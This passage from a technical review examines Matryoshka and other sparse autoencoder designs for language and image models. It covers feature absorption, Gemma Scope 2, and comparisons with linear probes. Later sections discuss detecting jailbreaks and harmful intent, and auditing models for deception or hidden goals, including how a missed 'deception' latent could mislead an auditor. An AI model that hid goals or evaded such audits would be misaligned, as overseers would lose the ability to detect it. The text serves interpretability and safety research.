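A parent latent can also activate more weakly without turning off. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, call this "soft" absorption. They compared six SAE designs on the activations of three image encoders, including CLIP, which learns from images and captions. The six included the Matryoshka SAE from the joint paper and another Matryoshka design that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary.

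For most designs, they first had to work out which latents were parents and children. They linked two latents if one was usually active whenever the other was, using 500,000 images, and then tested the links on another 500,000. The main checks were:

- whether the parent is active when the child is active, which detects full absorption;
- whether the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active;
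- whether the parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child.

The Matryoshka designs reduced full absorption but remained prone to partial absorption. Grandien and colleagues conclude that strong child activations tend to weaken the parent. That reading is plausible, but inconsistent activation strengths aren't always a fault. As they note, a model's confidence that something is an egg may reasonably be higher than its confidence that the egg came from a chicken.

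The result seems to conflict with hedging, which makes parent latents fire more strongly when a child is present. Both can be true, because the balance between the two effects may differ between parent-child pairs. The measurements also differ, since Grandien and colleagues compared images that all activate at least one child, while the toy models compare the parent's activation with and without a child.

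The joint paper's design also did poorly at arranging latents in a hierarchy. On CLIP, its latents formed 99 groups of parents and children, compared with 225 for an ordinary TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of active latents per input, and 1,372 for the other Matryoshka design. Most of its latents were abstract, with no clear step from general to specific. These tests cover only images, so they don't overturn the language-model results, but they show that less absorption doesn't guarantee a useful hierarchy.

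### A theory of when families share a latent

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to predict when absorption is the optimal solution, but they use "absorption" to mean that one parent latent, such as "fruit", replaces the separate latents of a whole family, such as apple, banana and pear. The term usually means that the parent latent fails to fire.

In their model, each child consists of the shared parent direction plus its own part of length α, and every active latent costs λ. When k children are active, separate child latents reconstruct everything at a cost of kλ. A single parent latent costs only λ but misses the children's own parts, an error of α²k. The parent latent alone is therefore cheaper when

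λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With three active children and an α² of 0.25, the threshold is 0.375. The prediction was within 6% of the observed threshold in all 30 synthetic settings. That test compared the losses of the two solutions directly, so it mostly confirms the arithmetic. Trained SAEs, a harder test, came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they learned a parent latent along with latents for the children's own parts.

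Zhang and colleagues also tested public SAEs for Pythia-160M on word families from WordNet, a dictionary of related concepts. Their preregistered measure failed, with a correlation of +0.41 where they had required −0.6 or lower. They traced this to differences in family size and developed a new measure, which they finalized before testing it on unseen families. It gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at the two layers they had chosen. This supports a link between the theory and the structure of real SAEs, but none of the SAEs tested were Matryoshka SAEs.

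Zhang and colleagues argue that the threshold falls to α² for Matryoshka SAEs. If the first latent already represents the parent, the only remaining choice is whether to activate a latent for each child's own part, which adds λ to the loss and removes α². But this requires the first latent to point exactly at the parent, which they acknowledge their model doesn't guarantee without a further assumption. Hedging is a reason to doubt that it does. Their argument therefore applies to an idealized Matryoshka SAE, and is only weak evidence about whether real ones solve absorption in the usual sense.

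### Matching pursuit SAEs

Other researchers have tried to handle hierarchies by changing how an SAE selects its latents. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. It picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. The child should be easier to find once the parent's contribution has been subtracted.

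They tested this on 20 artificial features, including three parents with three children each. BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs avoided it, but their sibling latents pointed partly away from each other, as in Chanin's toy model. The matching pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the relations between siblings, as long as the siblings' true directions didn't overlap too much.

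The advantage did not carry over to language models. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) compared the designs on Gemma-2-2B with about 32,000 latents. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did worse than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and the worst reconstruction. Chanin cautions that the analysis was not rigorous, but another group's later tests on GPT-2 small also found more absorption in matching pursuit SAEs than in ordinary ones.

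One likely reason is that choosing latents in sequence doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, because a latent that combines a parent feature and its child still explains in one step what would otherwise take two. Another is the tendency to fit accidental overlaps between features, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in their synthetic benchmark.

### Tree SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but doesn't record which child belongs to which parent. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds these links into the SAE. It divides the latents into layers and assigns each latent at most one parent, from an earlier layer. A child can fire only if its parent fires. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each layer, much like the nested loss. Training periodically moves inactive children to parents that need more children.

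This rules out full absorption between a linked parent and child, because silencing the parent also silences the child. An unlinked latent can still absorb the parent, and a forced link may not mean anything. Grandien and colleagues found the second problem in H-SAE, another design with built-in links. Its children fired consistently with their parents but were often more abstract than the parents or had no clear meaning.

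Cao and colleagues also show why two latents firing together is poor evidence of a hierarchy. In one of their SAEs, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", so it looked like the parent of a latent for politics. They therefore also require both latents to be among the five that best match the child concept's direction, which they find with a linear probe. The image study relied on firing together to identify hierarchies, so some of its pairs may be unrelated too.

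On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better. They also had many more parent-child pairs that met both conditions, though this comparison favors them because Cao and colleagues designed the training to produce such pairs. Tree SAEs' advantage on absorption appeared mainly in a smaller dictionary of about 6,000 latents and largely disappeared at larger sizes. They also had many more latents that never fire, and some of their links still failed the second condition.

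## Who uses them, and do they make SAEs more useful for safety?

The largest use of Matryoshka training so far is in Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of SAEs and related tools that Google DeepMind released in December 2025. It covers Gemma 3, a family of open language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind describes it as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab, with more than 1 trillion trained parameters (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Other researchers have applied Matryoshka SAEs to image models and a recommender system, or have developed the method further. Researchers disagree about whether any of this helps make AI systems safer, and some of the strongest doubts come from DeepMind's own interpretability team.

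### Gemma Scope 2

The collection has SAEs for three places in every layer of each model, with up to about 1 million latents. It also has transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of one of the model's processing steps from that step's input. Researchers can use transcoders to trace how latents in one layer contribute to latents in later layers.

According to Google DeepMind, Matryoshka training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope", the 2024 predecessor of Gemma Scope 2. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), doesn't test this. It doesn't compare SAEs trained with and without the nested loss, and it doesn't report the prefix lengths. Its only analysis of the loss is a plot of how often each latent fires. Early latents fire more often than later ones, as we would expect if they have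 to reconstruct the activations on their own, but this doesn't show whether the loss reduces absorption.

McDougall and colleagues also list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting. The announcement doesn't specify which flaws it means. If it means absorption, the tests on Gemma-2-2B support the claim well, but the team did not repeat them on the largest Gemma 3 model, which is about ten times as big.

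The fixed order of latents did have a practical use. Some of the tools cover several layers at once and take a lot of compute to train, so the team initialized them from existing single-layer SAEs, taking a prefix of the latents from each. At first this produced many duplicates, because neighboring layers often represent the same concept. The team then went through the layers in order and skipped latents too similar to one already chosen.

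The technical paper doesn't cite Nabeshima's post, the parallel version or the joint paper, although Neel Nanda co-wrote both the technical paper and the joint paper.

### Image models and a recommender system

Researchers developed one Matryoshka design for CLIP, the image-and-caption model, in parallel with the joint paper. It is the design in Grandien and colleagues' comparison that nests the number of active latents. Its developers used it to examine a classifier that predicts gender from photographs. Strengthening the latents for beards and glasses moved the predictions toward "male", and strengthening the one for blond hair moved them toward "female".

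Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, nested the dictionary itself. They trained the SAE on small patches of each image instead of on one vector for the whole image, so that users can see where in a picture a concept occurs. To find parent-child pairs, they calculated the fraction of one latent's total activation that falls on patches where another latent is also active. If "sailboat" has a total activation of 10, and 9 of that falls on patches where "boat" is active, the score is 0.9. If the score is above a chosen threshold, "boat" becomes the parent of "sailboat".

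Working with patches avoids some false links, because things like cows and fields appear together less often in a patch than in a whole photograph. Two latents can still fire together without being related, which was Cao and colleagues' objection. However, human raters found the links largely accurate, and the system performed about as well as conventional image models at classification, segmentation and captioning. Those results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the nested loss contributed.

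The recommender study directly compares a Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary one, but on a measure that matters less here. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained a system on purchases and ratings from Amazon's fashion section. The system represents each user and each product as a vector of 20 numbers, and predicts a user's interest in a product from how well their vectors match. They then trained a Matryoshka SAE with 50 latents and ten prefixes, and an ordinary SAE of the same width, on the product vectors.

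Both SAEs preserved the recommendations about equally well, with an AUC of 0.775 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.769 for the ordinary one. AUC is the chance that a system ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Alfasi and colleagues did not report whether the Matryoshka latents were easier to interpret than the ordinary ones, although easier interpretation is the main reason to use nested training.

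Alfasi and colleagues also identified six latents linked to women's clothing and changed their strength for 50 users. Women's products made up 53% of the recommendations before the change, 54% with the latents multiplied by 1.5, and 52% with them halved. In a list of 50 products, one percentage point is half a product. The shifts are in the expected direction, but they didn't test whether changing six unrelated latents would have a similar effect. They credit the joint paper for the method.

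### Distilled Matryoshka SAEs

Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different latents, so an interpretation of one may not carry over to the other. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find a small set of latents that stay useful across training runs. They also build on the joint paper, and started from one of the Matryoshka SAEs that the SAEBench team had released for Gemma-2-2B. Each cycle of their method has four steps:

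1. They take the latents in the smallest prefix and score each one by its effect on the language model's predictions. On a given token, the score is |a × (g · d)|, where a is the latent's activation, d its decoder direction, and g the gradient of the prediction loss. A latent scores highly if it is strongly active in a direction to which the predictions are sensitive.
2. They rank the latents by their scores on the tokens where they matter most, and keep the smallest group that accounts for 90% of the total. This group is the core.
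3. They train a new Matryoshka SAE in which the core belongs to every prefix. They copy and freeze only the directions that the core latents use to read the activations, and everything else starts from random values.
4. They score the latents again and choose a new core.

After seven cycles, 197 of the dictionary's about 65,000 latents had appeared in both of the last two cores. Martin-Linares and Ling also trained an SAE with a random core of the same size. That SAE almost stopped using its core during training, while the SAE with the distilled core kept using its core, so the 197 directions are useful to a newly trained SAE.

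New SAEs built around this core did better than standard Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench tests, particularly absorption and RAVEL, but their automated interpretability scores fell sharply at low L0. In the main experiments, the core latents didn't count toward the sparsity limit, which could have given the new SAEs an advantage. A version that counted them showed similar trends.

The experiment is weaker evidence that separate training runs would find the same latents, because each core came from the previous one and the first came from a single SAE. A stronger test would be to run the whole procedure from several unrelated SAEs and compare the results. Freezing the reading directions doesn't guarantee identical latents, because their thresholds and decoder directions can still change. Finding the core takes several full training runs, but reusing it adds no compute.

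### Tests against linear probes

Google DeepMind hopes that researchers will use Gemma Scope 2 to study problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Earlier in 2025, however, its interpretability team had lowered the priority of basic SAE research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that this followed disappointing results of their own and similar results from other groups.

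Their main test was detecting harmful intent in user prompts. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They used the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 and about 4,000 training prompts, some with jailbreaks added. A further 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and included jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts combined harmful text with an innocent request, such as listing synonyms for the text's key words.

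A linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE latent did much worse. Classifiers that combined several latents nearly matched the probe on familiar prompts but transferred less well to unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the SAEs and the probe.

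Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by about 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues also consider the possibility that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly. They add that the SAEs may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso have proposed hedging as one cause of weak SAE probes.

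In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar, because one task can't show that SAEs are a poor tool in general. They asked whether someone who already has good standard methods would gain anything from SAEs. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on new examples, once choosing from five standard methods and once from those five plus SAE probes.

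With plenty of training data, the selection picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't improve average performance when training examples were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other. Compared directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, they did no better when some labels were wrong and often did worse on new kinds of text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French, because it had learned the English phrase rather than the concept.

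An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. They used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had at first used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 of their datasets, SAEs beat the baseline more often, but much of the gain disappeared when they used a better baseline.

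| SAE probe | Standard method | Share of tasks SAEs won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest activation in the prompt | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of a last-token probe and one that learns which tokens matter | 8.7% |

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the team found a strong baseline.

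Smith and colleagues also point to negative results on other tasks. Farrell and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous knowledge, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found that linear probes were better at detecting deception. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering models. These results agree with those from SAEBench, where simple baselines beat SAEs on several tasks.

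Most of this evidence doesn't concern Matryoshka SAEs, because the SAEs tested had no nested loss. Smith and colleagues used the original Gemma Scope SAEs and versions trained further on chat data. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope and a similar collection for Llama, another open model family, in their main experiments.

Kantamneni and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs in a smaller comparison of eight designs. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The SAEs had only about 16,000 latents, and in SAEBench the Matryoshka advantage was clearest at 65,000, so the comparison may understate the benefit of nested training. Still, it showed no improvement large enough to change the overall result.

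### Finding concepts nobody has labeled

Linear probes can find only what researchers already have labels for. With an SAE, a researcher can look through the latents for something unexpected, which Martin-Linares and Ling call the clearest advantage of SAEs.

Both negative studies contain examples. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. A classifier could have learned this difference instead of harmful intent, so the team removed it and similar differences from the data. This probably helped the linear probe in the final comparison, which would mean the comparison slightly understates the value of SAEs.

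Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset had labeled as correct. They had three language models relabel 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the original on 25%. On the mislabeled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe using 128 latents, and both were much more accurate than logistic regression.

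However, standard methods could find the same problems. Logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabeled sentences. In another dataset, an SAE latent showed that AI-written texts tended to end in a period, while human texts tended to end in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at where it responded most strongly. SAEs still have some advantage because they separate many possible explanations, while a probe gives only one direction. Existing websites also make it easy to look up what a latent responds to.

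These examples are about faults in datasets, but auditing models would be a more important use for safety. In an audit, investigators look for hidden goals or deception in a model without knowing what form they take. At DeepMind, Smith and colleagues count auditing among the "signs of life" for SAEs and are especially interested in using them to investigate unexplained model behavior. But McDougall and colleagues, also at DeepMind, still list as an open problem whether SAEs can show that a model is planning deceptively or pursuing a hidden goal.

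Nested training may matter more in an audit than in the probing tests. A probe can combine several latents to make up for gaps in any one of them, which is harder for an auditor who reads latents one at a time. For example, if a general "deception" latent doesn't activate on one kind of lie because a narrower latent has absorbed it, the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model is being honest. Reducing absorption would make this mistake less likely. This is inferred from how absorption works, though, and confirming it would take an audit that compares nested and ordinary SAEs on the same model.

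### Better SAEs or better safety tools?

Bussmann and colleagues regard Matryoshka SAEs as "a superior alternative for practical tasks" because these SAEs can grow very large while keeping both general and specific features. On this view, at least some of the faults of SAEs come from the training method, and a better method can fix them. The fall in absorption on Gemma-2-2B supports this. Smith and colleagues partly agree. They call Matryoshka SAEs an optimistic sign and recommend more work of the same kind, in which researchers pick a known fault, work out its cause and check that a change reduces it.

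They disagree about how much to expect from it. Smith and colleagues doubt that all the faults can be fixed and say it is very hard to tell the fixable ones from the fundamental ones. They also question whether models have a single set of "true concepts" for SAEs to find. They argue that if SAEs were a major advance, it should be easier to find realistic tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods.

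Nanda co-wrote the joint paper, both negative studies and the technical paper for Gemma Scope 2, so this isn't a dispute between two separate camps. Someone can consistently believe that Matryoshka SAEs are better than other SAEs and that SAEs as a whole have received too much attention.

SAEs can miss features, a fault that nested training doesn't directly address. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features and found that the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. In the conference version, three of four designs recovered 7 to 9% while explaining about 71% of the variance.

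This doesn't contradict the high F1 scores of Matryoshka SAEs in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, because those scores don't measure how many features an SAE finds. The SAEs there had only a quarter as many latents as features, so most features could not have their own latent. An audit needs both accurate latents and good coverage, since a dangerous feature without a latent could go unnoticed however well the other latents work. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

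A direct test of the nested loss would repeat the harmful-intent experiment with two sets of SAEs that differ only in that loss. Gemma Scope 2 has no matching SAEs trained without the nested loss, so someone would have to train them.
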